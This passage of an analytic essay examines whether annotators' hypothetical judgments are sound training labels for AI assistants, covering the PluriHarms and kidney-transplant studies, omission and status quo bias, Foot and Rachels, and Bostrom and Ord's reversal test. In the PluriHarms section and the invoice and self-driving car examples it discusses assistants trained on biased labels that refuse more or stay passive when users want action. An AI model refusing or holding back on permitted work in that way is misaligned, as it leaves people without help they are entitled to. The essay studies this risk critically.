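The second dataset is closer to the subject because its ratings are fully hypothetical judgments. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to imagine that someone sends a message to an AI assistant and receives a helpful, accurate reply. For each of 150 messages, every participant rated how harmful this would be, from 0 (a question about today's weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). A language model had written the messages at eleven levels from harmless to harmful, and the researchers took 64% of them from the middle three levels, where they expected people to disagree.

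No one rated the same message twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar messages. They found seven they could use and judged three of these to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average for first wording | Average for second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to take apart an app's code to find security flaws | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
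| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

One person gave the two reactor messages 100 and 0. The technical pairs produced far more conflicting ratings than the everyday one, as we would expect if people improvise most on topics they know least about. But there were only three pairs, and the Goldman Sachs question is so harmless that its ratings had little room to vary. A single researcher also decided which pairs were equivalent. The first reactor message is about how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second is about how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown, so a reader could reasonably find the first more alarming.

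### How the filter changes the labels

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms messages and moves the average rating by about 13 points. Seven pairs could not rank 100 people, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of inconsistency. They had three language models sort the messages into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five messages, they then calculated:

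inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio far below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to messages on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes little difference to the ratings, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A careful rater can also get a high ratio. Suppose Ana and Ben both use the whole scale, with a variance of 800 in random sets, and both rate five privacy messages that range from an innocent question to a request for help with stalking. Ana rates them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, so her variance is 10 and her ratio is about 0.01. Ben rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, so his variance is 800 and his ratio is 1. The measure counts Ana as consistent and Ben as no better than random, although Ben has told the messages apart and Ana has reacted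 to the topic. Li and colleagues chose messages that differed in how harmful they were, so a careful reader's ratings ought to vary within a theme.

The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. To imitate ordinary labelling, where few people see each item, they repeatedly drew five annotators and called a message harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 messages, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

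Seventeen messages are 11% of the total. Seventeen and eleven together are 18.7%, so the headline figure probably adds up the effects of two opposite filters. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, so removing one half moves the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

The "consistent" half rated messages as more harmful, and the direction of this change matters more here than its size. A developer who used the filtered ratings to decide what an assistant should refuse would get one that refuses more, and refusing is usually a way of doing nothing. The stricter annotators may have been people like Ana, and the data cannot show that their preferences were more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say that whether filtering would improve one is an open question.

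### Which patient should get the kidney

A 2024 project tested whether people repeat their moral judgments about kidney transplants by asking fewer than 50 people more than once. Some of the same researchers then ran a much larger version, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They showed people pairs of invented patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about the patient: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work possible afterwards, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney.

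Participants could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and judged 60 pairs in each. Six pairs came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' sides each time, so that people would not recognise them. The six varied in difficulty:

- In two pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one fact favoured the other. In one of these, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but everything else, from children to criminal record, favoured the second.
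- In two pairs, two facts favoured each patient and the other four were equal.
- In two pairs, four facts favoured each patient.

Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results describe the 404 of those who completed at least three sessions.

Keswani and colleagues measured response instability as the share of times a person departed from their usual choice when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was much lower on the lopsided pairs than on the others.

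A participant who guessed at random would give their more common answer about 66% of the time on average over six showings of a pair, for an instability of about 34%. Over ten showings, the instability would be about 38%. Even the hardest pairs stayed well below that. If guessers accounted for all of the 6% instability on the easiest pairs, they would be only about one in six participants. However, these participants had passed attention checks and kept coming back, so people who label data in a hurry may be less consistent.

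People wavered more on pairs that were close calls by their own standards, which the researchers estimated from each person's answers to the other pairs. They also wavered more if they weighed many facts, and slightly more if they took longer to decide, which carelessness alone would not easily explain. Participants disagreed with each other on the same pairs on which individuals wavered, so some apparent disagreements about values may be uncertainty that they share.

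The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. They then split people at the median on both measures. The 147 people who were steady on both relied more and more on the one fact they cared about most. The 153 who were unsteady on both used the most facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

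Models were worse at predicting the choices of people whose answers were unsteady. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural version of the Bradley–Terry model on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on everyone's pooled answers and had a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the first model did. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would still be wrong whenever the person departed from it. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group also grew with the number of answers since training, which suggests that some people's standards changed over time as well as varying from one answer to the next.

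If so, a developer has to decide which standards to train on. People who used fewer facts in later sessions may have been tired, which would make their early answers better, or they may have been working out what they thought, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and will also need people's reasons. The study covered only days, and the participants were laypeople who knew that no patient would be affected.

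### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A label that would have been different on another day is less of a problem if the errors go in both directions. In the start version of the invoice scenario, the assistant pays only if it acts. Suppose 60 people in 100 want the invoice paid and 40 want the money held.

First, suppose each person records the wrong answer by accident one time in five, the top of the range in the kidney study. Twelve of the 60 who want to pay will say "hold", and eight of the 40 who want to hold will say "pay". That leaves 60 − 12 + 8 = 56 people saying "pay", which is still a majority because most of the errors cancel.

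Now suppose nobody slips, but the description draws 20 of the 100 towards whichever option lets the assistant do nothing. Twelve of them wanted to pay and now say "hold". The other eight already wanted to hold, so their answers do not change. The count for paying is 60 − 12 = 48. Only 12 labels are wrong instead of 20, but the majority has changed sides. Collecting more labels makes this worse:

| Labels collected | Share for paying, with random slips | Share for paying, with a shared lean |
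|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56%, give or take 10 points | 48%, give or take 10 points |
| 10,000 | 56%, give or take 1 point | 48%, give or take 1 point |

With 100 labels, a developer could not be sure of either result. With 10,000, the developer whose labels contain random errors learns the right answer, while the developer whose labels share a bias becomes confident in the wrong one.

If a share p of people want an option and each answer flips with probability e, the recorded share is 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), which is on the same side of one half as p for any e below 0.5. If instead the option is to act, and a share s of people choose inaction regardless of what they want, the recorded share for acting is (1 − s)p. When p = 0.6, an s of 17% is enough to reverse the majority. When p = 0.52, 4% is enough, so the majority is easiest to reverse on closely divided questions.

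Random slips still distort the scores a reward model learns. If they shrink a 60 to 40 split to 56 to 44, the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The reward model will rank the options correctly but treat the choice as closer than it is.

In PluriHarms, more than a fifth of annotators rated the two app-security messages over 30 points apart, but the average ratings differ by only one point because the differences went in both directions. About as many annotators rated the two reactor messages over 30 points apart, and those averages differ by 15 points.

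Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a standard dataset, choosing either the clearest or the closest comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the clearest comparisons left most of the signal intact. Reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it, and one of the models then ranked 40% of pairs differently, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. This is an extreme test, more like a shared bias than wavering, because a person who wavers on close comparisons would get about half of them wrong and Wu reversed every one.

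Repeating a question also fails to reveal a shared tendency to choose inaction, because someone who always chooses inaction gives the same answer every time. A developer who keeps only the most consistent annotators might therefore keep more of the people with this tendency. The kidney study could not have detected the tendency, because choosing either patient meant giving the kidney to somebody. The 20% in the example is invented, and only experiments with paired frames can show how strong the real tendency is.

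### What an unstable answer can still reveal

The Bradley–Terry model allows a person's answers to the same question to vary. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's, which represents a real but weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to read constructed preferences, and that training on them can be defensible. They make an exception for non-attitudes and for answers that vary with features a system should not learn, such as wording or the order of the options.

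The kidney results mostly support the view that unstable answers can still reflect real standards. If two patients have nearly equal claims by a person's own standards, that person should choose each of them about half the time. Someone with no standards would waver just as much on pairs where one patient had a much stronger claim, and few people did. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) made a similar reply to Converse. It used the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans held true attitudes, partly because a person's answers can vary over time without the attitude being absent or random. People in PluriHarms also had no trouble with clear cases, rating plainly harmful messages 92 on average and plainly harmless ones 7.

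Defenders can also say that better statistics will deal with the rest, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that no adjustment can extract a value from a response that contains none, and that standard noise models cope worst with errors that lean one way. The calculation above supports the second point. A model that allows for random mistakes would correct the 48% in the wrong direction, further from one half.

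The disagreement is then about which differences between two questions should count as superficial. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to judge a request by whether it says "boron controls" or "boron levels". Paired frames differ in a more substantial way, in whether the assistant causes the outcome or lets it happen. Someone who chooses inaction in both versions is inconsistent about outcomes but may still be consistently applying one rule to what the assistant does.

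## The case that these judgments express values and are the right thing to learn

A person who says "no" both to starting and to stopping the $4,000 payment may think it is worse for an assistant to send money to a fraudster than to let the payment go through. If so, a developer who corrects these answers removes a moral view from the training data.

The defence of such labels rests on two independent claims. One is that a label should record what a person judges right, whether or not they would act on it. The other is that favouring inaction or the status quo can be a sound judgment.

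### What people would do and what they think right

In a 2018 experiment, more people redirected an electric shock from five live mice to one than said they would when they only imagined the choice. The experimenters concluded that answers to imagined dilemmas are a poor guide to how people behave. Colman, Gold and Pulford replied in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019) that neither version of the experiment asked about moral judgment. People who imagined the mice answered the question "Would you press the button?", which asks them to predict their own behaviour, and a person can expect to press the button while thinking it wrong.

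Colman and colleagues had compared people's moral judgments with their actions in an earlier experiment with real stakes. Participants watched an animation that decided which children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal. In one version, they could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five. In another, they could save the five meals only by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the click permissible than the drag. Their actions did not differ significantly between the versions, although Colman and colleagues warn that this does not prove people acted alike in both. People's judgments of what was right were still related to what they did.

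Participants in that experiment judged redirecting a harm differently from using a child to block it. A system trained on the clicks and drags alone might never have learned the distinction.

One argument for learning from people's judgments rather than their behaviour is that an assistant is supposed to do what people think it should do, and people often fall short of their own standards. Colman and colleagues cite a study in which people said they would give up more money to spare others a mild shock than they gave up when the shocks were real. Few people would want an assistant that copied the less generous behaviour. Judging somebody else's conduct is also a familiar task. Hardly anyone will ever have to divert a trolley, but everyone has opinions about how politicians, doctors and neighbours behave, and an annotator who evaluates an AI system is doing much the same thing.

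Imagined dilemmas can also be useful even if they don't predict what anyone will do. Comparing a pair like the click and the drag shows which features of an action change people's judgments, and a reward model has to learn those features to score an unfamiliar case.

The argument is weaker if judgments about a described scene are poorly informed. Colman and colleagues mention the "hot-cold empathy gap", the tendency of calm people to underestimate how strong feelings will change what they want. If seeing a victim's distress shows someone a reason they had overlooked, their earlier judgment was the worse one. In another experiment by Colman and colleagues, where quiz players stood to lose their winnings, people's moral judgments also differed between the imagined and the real case. "Is it right?" is therefore a better question for developers to ask than "Would you do it?", but annotators can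 still misjudge a scene they have only read about.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Whether omission bias is an error depends on whether doing harm really is worse than allowing it, and philosophers disagree about that.

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the best-known defence of the distinction in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In her example, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. In one version, they hear of another person in danger elsewhere and cannot stop to help, so that person dies. In the other, the person is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Five people live and one dies in both versions, yet most people think it is acceptable to drive on only in the first. Foot argues that a person's right not to be interfered with is stronger than their right to be helped, so it takes more to justify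 running someone over than to justify failing to rescue them. A reward model that learned only to count deaths would score the two versions the same.

The American philosopher James Rachels made the best-known attack on the idea that killing is in itself worse than letting die in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, Smith and Jones will each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones enters the bathroom intending to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. If allowing harm were in itself less bad than doing it, Jones would have some defence, and Rachels thought it obvious that he had none. He suggested that killing seems worse because most of the killings people hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors with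 humane motives.

The subjects of Spranca and colleagues judged pairs matched in the same way and often disagreed with Rachels, who would have called that a mistake. Foot's defenders can answer that the difference between doing and allowing harm may matter in some cases and not in others. Jones wanted the boy dead and could have saved him with one hand, and neither was true of Foot's rescuers. The bathroom case shows that some people who allow harm are as bad as those who do it, but showing that this is always so takes a further argument.

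Even if Foot is right, her principle does not justify every label that favours inaction. It protects one person from being harmed for the benefit of others. In the vaccination study by Ritov and Baron, the vaccine put at risk the same child it would protect, so a parent who refused it, though it was the safer option, was not protecting anyone from being harmed for someone else's benefit. Foot's principle gives that parent little support, and much more to an annotator who won't let an assistant empty one customer's account to rescue five others.

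### Reasons to keep what exists

Status quo bias also has defenders, who start with its definition. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define it as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, which makes it an error by definition. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines it as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and then asks whether this is ever rational.

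Some reasons for keeping the status quo are uncontroversial. Nebel accepts that the metric system might be better for the United States but notes that the cost of switching could outweigh the benefit. Someone who has owned only Apple computers may reasonably stay with them because they are unsure what the alternative would be like. A cyclist may always take the same route to avoid working out a better one each morning.

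Nebel imagines a case without such reasons, in which a genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The genie would change every road sign and give every driver vivid memories of driving on that side. Nebel says many people would see no reason to prefer the left merely because Britain drives on the left now.

It is hard to say why a preference for the status quo would be a mistake. Many economists judge preferences only by whether they are informed and consistent. Nebel replies that more information often does not remove status quo bias, because researchers have found it even where people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the existing option. The preference is not obviously arbitrary either. Basing a preference on what exists now is no stranger than caring about what happens to oneself, and economists do not call self-interest irrational. Nebel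 concludes that condemning the bias requires a view about what people have reason to want, beyond what they do want.

A developer who treats people's choices as the only standard of good behaviour can't use those choices to show that a consistent preference for the status quo is wrong. The developer needs a standard from outside the labels to correct them.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends the status quo in *Rescuing conservatism*, arguing for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when something more valuable could replace it. His three grounds are that people value some things as the particular things they are, value others because of a personal connection to them, and should accept some things as given. Nebel illustrates this with the Book of Job, in which Job loses his children and later has ten more. A father has reason to prefer that the first children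 had lived, however good the new ones are.

Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, turns the idea into a formula. If an existing thing has value x, and its being that particular thing adds Δ(x), then a replacement of value y is justified only when

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a town has an old mural worth 10, and any mural counts for an extra 3 if it already exists. The town should replace the old mural with a new one worth 14 but not with one worth 12.

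Bader shows that adding value to things because they exist leads to trouble. Suppose the town wrongly chooses the mural worth 12 over the one worth 14. Once the mural exists, it gains 3 and counts as 15, so the town no longer has reason to replace it, and the earlier mistake has become correct. Bader also asks whether existing bad things should count as worse because they exist. If they do, an eyesore of −10 counts as −13, and the town should replace it with one of −12. That one then counts as −15, so the town should replace it with one of −14. Each change looks like an improvement, but the town gets steadily uglier. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that people must respect than to add points to their value.

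Other philosophers doubt that Cohen's examples require a new principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who care only about outcomes can explain many of them by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value, so that an old mural may be worth more than it looks. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also argues that the examples do not favour Cohen's view over ordinary theories of value, but constructs a different case that does, at least for those who share his attitude.

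Cohen's view applies only to things worth valuing for their own sake. It could justify a label that trains an assistant to keep a family's original letters rather than replace them with cleaner copies. It gives no reason to keep the shares that a great-uncle happened to own in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiment. Nebel accepts this limit and claims only that status quo bias is sometimes rational.

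### How the reversal test works

Defenders of a bias can always say that it expresses a value, so a developer needs a way to check. Bostrom and Ord proposed one in a debate about whether safe technology for raising human intelligence would have good consequences. Many people thought it would not, because smarter people might become bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord asked whether lowering everyone's intelligence would be good. Nearly everyone who opposed raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it.

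Their general procedure has three steps:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, which people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same people about changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If they also reject that, ask them why the present level is better than a little more and a little less.

If people think a small change to some quantity in either direction would make things worse, but cannot give a reason, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. A quantity can usually take many values, and a small change either way makes things worse at only a few of them. It would be a coincidence if the current value happened to be one of those few.

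Sometimes it is, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four replies that could show it:

- Evolution may have tuned the quantity, as it probably tuned the size of the human heart relative to the body.
- The cost of changing may exceed the benefit.
- The possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because an unknown outcome may also turn out better than expected.
- The change may replace existing people with different ones, and some ethical theories count only benefits to people who will exist anyway.

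They think all four replies fail for intelligence but that the second can succeed in other cases. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to redesign clothes, buildings and vehicles.

The downsides and risks of higher intelligence are hard to weigh, and the weighing may itself be biased, so Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test. Imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and that a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to keep intelligence at its old level, even though leaving it out leads to the same higher intelligence that people rejected at the start. Anyone who refuses to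 add the poison has already taken the downsides and risks of higher intelligence into account.

The same test can work for an AI system. Suppose a firm's assistant may order spare parts from European suppliers without asking, up to $500 an order, at a time when a dollar buys one euro. Annotators reject both raising the limit to the equivalent of €1,000 and lowering it to €250. Under the simple test, they have to explain why €500 is right. They might say that the firm adjusted the limit for years until the complaints stopped, which would be a good answer. The limit would be hard to defend if the firm's first manager just picked a round number.

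Suppose the dollar loses half its value, so that $500 buys only €250 worth of parts. The firm raises the limit to $1,000 to restore the old €500. Later the dollar recovers, and the assistant can order €1,000 worth of parts at a time. The developer asks whether the firm should cut the limit back to $500. Annotators who say "yes" appear to have a real view that €500 is about right, just as people might have a real view about height. Annotators who say "no" accept the €1,000 limit they first rejected, which is strong evidence that their first answer favoured €500 only because it was the existing limit.

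But keeping the higher limit at the last step also requires no action. An annotator who dislikes intervening will say "no" to lowering it without wanting the assistant to place larger orders. Bostrom and Ord restrict their argument to consequences and accept that the distinction between acting and allowing might make a moral difference between the two situations. A developer who cares about omission bias would have to ask the last question in two ways. In one, the limit stays at $1,000 unless someone lowers it, and in the other it returns to $500 unless someone renews it. Only people who want the higher limit will choose it both times.

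### Objections to the reversal test

The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down. An assistant either pays an invoice or does not, so annotators have no opposite change to consider and a developer has to use paired frames instead. Bostrom and Ord concede that the simple test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

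Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, questions the whole attempt to cancel people's bias towards what exists. He argues that this attachment is an emotional inclination, and that such inclinations probably survive because they do some good. Bostrom and Ord's treatment of evolution suggests a reply. An inherited tendency is a good guide only where conditions resemble those that shaped it. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people when food was scarce but harms them now. Human ancestors never supervised AI systems, so an inherited attachment to what exists may be a poor guide to that work. The tendency might still help if it amounts to general caution towards anything unfamiliar, but in that case a developer can test whether the caution is useful.

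Nebel's deeper objection is that, if Cohen is right, someone can give a reason for opposing both an increase and a decrease in intelligence, because either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as a culture's way of life. Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, because the test concerns consequences and he denied that morality is only about producing good ones. Nebel thinks the test does apply but that some conservatives can pass it, because doing right can make an outcome better.

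Nebel imagines that two strangers are drowning and that he could save both by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. If only the number of deaths counted, it would be better to take it. But he finds it plausible that the world in which he leaves the lifebuoy with his mother is better overall, partly because he acts rightly in it. Anyone who agrees can include a moral objection to acting among the consequences to be weighed in Bostrom and Ord's test. Some answers that they wanted the test to expose will then count as justified.

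The reversal test is therefore better at prompting people to give reasons than at separating value from bias by itself. Bostrom and Ord suggest a modest use for it, which is to infer that bias affected people's earlier judgment if their considered judgment changes after the test. A developer could show the forty annotators from the invoice example both of their answers and ask whether they stand by them. Those who change an answer have supplied a better label. Those who don't may hold Foot's view, or they may be defending their first answer, as most of Wu's participants did when they explained choices they had never made.

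### When the agent is an AI acting for someone else

The reasons to favor inaction and the existing state were mostly developed for people deciding for themselves. Some of these reasons change when an AI system decides for a person.

The cyclist's reason for keeping the usual route is the weakest. It saves the rider from thinking, but a computer can compare twenty routes in a moment. Switching costs still count, but they fall on the user, and an assistant that can fill in the forms may reduce them. Attachment also belongs to the user. If a woman loves her late husband's badly organised bookshelves, an assistant should leave them alone. An annotator who has never met her can only guess at her attachment, or perhaps report feelings about bookshelves in general.

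Foot's distinction applies to an assistant too, since people have a right not to be harmed by a machine. But the assistant's job also matters. Nobody expects a passer-by to check a company's payments, but a bookkeeper who notices a suspicious one and lets it go has failed at the job. An assistant that handles a firm's bills is closer to the bookkeeper, so the excuse that it only allowed the loss is much weaker in the stop version of the invoice example. Foot's defence of the distinction therefore does little to support those forty double noes.

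Machines can also cause harm by continuing what they are already doing. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, describe a self-driving car that is about to hit three pedestrians and could turn to hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction would stay on course, which they say is not a neutral choice. Foot's first version of the trolley problem, in 1967, supports this view. The person choosing is the driver of a runaway tram, who would kill five people by doing nothing, so she thought he should steer towards the one. A bystander has a stronger case for doing nothing, but the car is in the driver's position because it would itself hit the pedestrians.

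People may also expect machines to act where they would excuse a human for not acting. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a story in which either a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train, killing one person to save several. Participants more strongly expected the robot to divert the train, and they blamed it more than the man if it did not. The result comes from one kind of extreme story, and AI assistants are very different from a repair robot. If the result holds more widely, training an assistant on judgments about human actors will teach it to hold back more often than people want a machine to. Labels should at least name the agent that will act.

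Dentella and colleagues use the car in a broader argument against removing human biases from language models by default. They note that researchers have begun to reduce these biases without asking whether that is desirable, and they dispute two assumptions behind the work. The first is that biases only do harm. People accept a treatment more readily when a doctor gives its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% death rate. This breaks a rule of logic, but a doctor who knows the patient's alternatives may choose the wording deliberately. The second is that a model without biases would be neutral. It would not be, because steering the car towards one person also requires a moral view.

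They say developers can either remove all such biases and accept strict logic as the standard, or keep the ones that work well in practice. The second option requires someone to decide what counts as working well, and the answer varies with the situation and the people involved. The article is a commentary and includes no experiment comparing the decisions of more and less biased models. Its argument also applies to developers who leave a bias in place. A company that trains on the forty double noes without correction has chosen a car that stays on course, even if nobody there discussed it.

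A developer can still learn something about which view a set of labels expresses, because the two explanations predict different answers. People who hold Foot's view should favour inaction when acting would harm someone who has not agreed to it. That preference should be much weaker when the assistant's job is to prevent the harm or when the assistant is itself the danger, and it should disappear when nobody can be harmed, as in choosing the colour of a new car. People who simply dislike acting should give much the same answers in all these cases.

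## How strong the two biases are in answers about imagined scenarios

If the two biases are small, a developer can treat hypothetical judgments as evidence of what people want without settling the rest of the philosophical dispute. If they are large, the developer needs to correct the labels first. People who think annotators make up their answers expect the size of the biases to depend on how the question is asked. People who think the answers express values expect almost no bias where nobody can be harmed.

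Psychologists have measured both biases since the late 1980s, mostly with imagined scenarios, including one about the colour of a new car.

### Staying with what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave their questionnaire in class to 486 unpaid students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. Each student saw only one version of each problem. When the great-uncle's heir could choose only between the moderately risky company and a riskier one, 60% of students picked the moderate one in the neutral version, 63% if the uncle had already invested in it, and 44% if he had invested in the riskier one.

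They tested 66 options in this way. For 46 of them, the share was highest when the option was the status quo, lower in the neutral version, and lowest when something else was the status quo. Two lines summarise the pooled results:

share choosing the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

share choosing any other option = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

The students chose as if 17 in 100 of them kept whatever they had and the other 83 chose as they would have in the neutral version. Two options that would otherwise split people evenly would then split them about 59 to 41 in favor of the status quo. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10% would choose in the neutral version gains about 15 percentage points, while one that 80% would choose gains about 3. It is unclear whether 17% of people have a strong bias or everyone has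 a mild one, because no student answered two versions of the same problem.

Numerical answers also shifted toward the status quo. Students dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the commissioner had given it 300,000.

A person's own earlier answer can also become the status quo. Students running an imaginary airline chose a small or large fleet for each of two years and could switch at no cost. When the first year's forecast was poor, 43% chose the large fleet. When the same poor forecast came in the second year, after a good first year, 57% did. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, but the result is worrying for labelling, where one person may answer hundreds of related questions in a row.

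Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) judged the original study too small to give precise estimates. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, they repeated four of the problems with two groups of just over 300 Americans. The bias reappeared when people divided a road-safety budget, invested the inheritance, or chose between college jobs. In the first run of the budget problem, the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 would raise an option's share of choices from 25% to about 45%.

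The fourth problem was about choosing a car's colour. In the 1988 experiment, 76% of students chose silver if they had already ordered silver, and 50% if they had ordered another colour. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent effect. Red and tan gained from being the status quo in the second run but not in the first, and silver did slightly worse as the status quo. They suggest that changing a car's colour only requires telling the dealer, while someone who imagines changing jobs may also imagine moving house and losing friends, even if the question doesn't mention either. Some of what looks like status quo bias may therefore be a sensible response to drawbacks that the researchers left out of the description.

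### Separating inaction from the existing state

In all four problems, keeping the status quo also meant doing nothing, so the results mix the two biases. Research on vaccination isolated the reluctance to act.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills. They asked how many deaths from side effects the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. The vaccine would save lives overall if it caused up to 9 deaths. 9% of the students went that high, 57% gave a number from 1 to 8, and 23% would tolerate none. Some students objected to compulsion itself, so an answer below 9 does not always show a reluctance to cause harm.

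A second version of the question dealt with that objection. The programme was still compulsory, but the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The share of students accepting 9 deaths rose from 9% to 47%. Many students had been unwilling to kill a child who would otherwise have lived.

Foot's principle could explain that refusal, since a compulsory programme sacrifices some children for others, but it gives little support to a parent deciding for one child. In another experiment in the same paper, however, students made the decision both as lawmakers and as parents, and they were about as cautious in both roles. On average they would tolerate 5.8 deaths in 10,000 as lawmakers and 5.5 as parents.

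Spranca and colleagues compared a disease that kills 20% of patients with a treatment that kills 15%. In 13% of cases, subjects refused the treatment and said they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the researchers swapped the two risks, so that doing nothing was safer, subjects preferred the treatment in only 2% of cases. The 11-point difference roughly measures the bias after allowing for people who choose the worse option for other reasons.

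Neither study could show whether people were avoiding action or avoiding change. Ritov and Baron tested this in 1992 with the four investors and then with choices of their own. In the first experiment, 20 students ranked the four men by how bad each would feel. They thought Henry, who had spoken up to keep his shares, would feel worst, and so worse than Frank, whose shares had changed because he kept quiet. The order of these two cases was the same in four other stories.

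In the second, 50 students made everyday choices between two options, such as lending rules for a library or terms for a student loan. Each choice came in nine versions. Students sometimes had to press a key to change the current rule, and sometimes to stop a change already on its way.

Ritov and Baron compared pairs of versions that differed only in which option required action. Students gave conflicting answers in about a quarter of these pairs, and 72% of the conflicts favoured inaction. So roughly 18% of all pairs had conflicts favouring inaction and 7% had conflicts favouring action, again a difference of 11 points. In pairs that differed only in which option was the status quo, students contradicted themselves just as often, but only 51% of the conflicts favoured the status quo, which is close to the even split expected if people waver at random.

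A third experiment, with 25 students, set the two biases against each other. It presented one option as the current state, which would change to the other unless the student objected. When students had earlier preferred the current option, they let it go without objecting 27% of the time. When they had preferred the new option, they objected to getting it only 10% of the time.

The reluctance to act therefore seems to account for most of the effect. Some status quo bias remained, though. When both options required a key press, so that nobody could choose by doing nothing, 62% of the conflicts favoured the status quo. The samples were also small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

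These results are evidence that the preference for inaction isn't purely moral. Students still leaned towards the option that needed no action when the choice was about a library's lending rules, which harm nobody. But Ritov and Baron had first adjusted each pair of options until the student found them equally attractive, so even a slight reluctance to act could decide the choice. That reluctance may matter much less when one option is clearly better.

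### Later tests and the pooled estimate

One reason critics doubted the early work was the vaccination question. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed that such studies had shown a bias, and argued that the question required people to make complicated trade-offs between probabilities. When they instead asked people to rate symptoms, 60% rated the disease and the side effects as equally serious, and only 8% rated the side effects as worse.

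Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, ran a stricter version of that test. They asked 202 women to imagine a one-year-old child suffering either from a disease the mother had chosen not to vaccinate against or from the side effects of a vaccine she had chosen. The women rated the severity of 24 symptoms, such as vomiting and headache, and their ratings were no higher when the vaccine was the cause. This is good evidence that the cause does not change how bad people think a symptom is. But a parent can agree that the headaches are equally painful and still refuse to be the one who causes them, so the result is only weak evidence about choices or blame.

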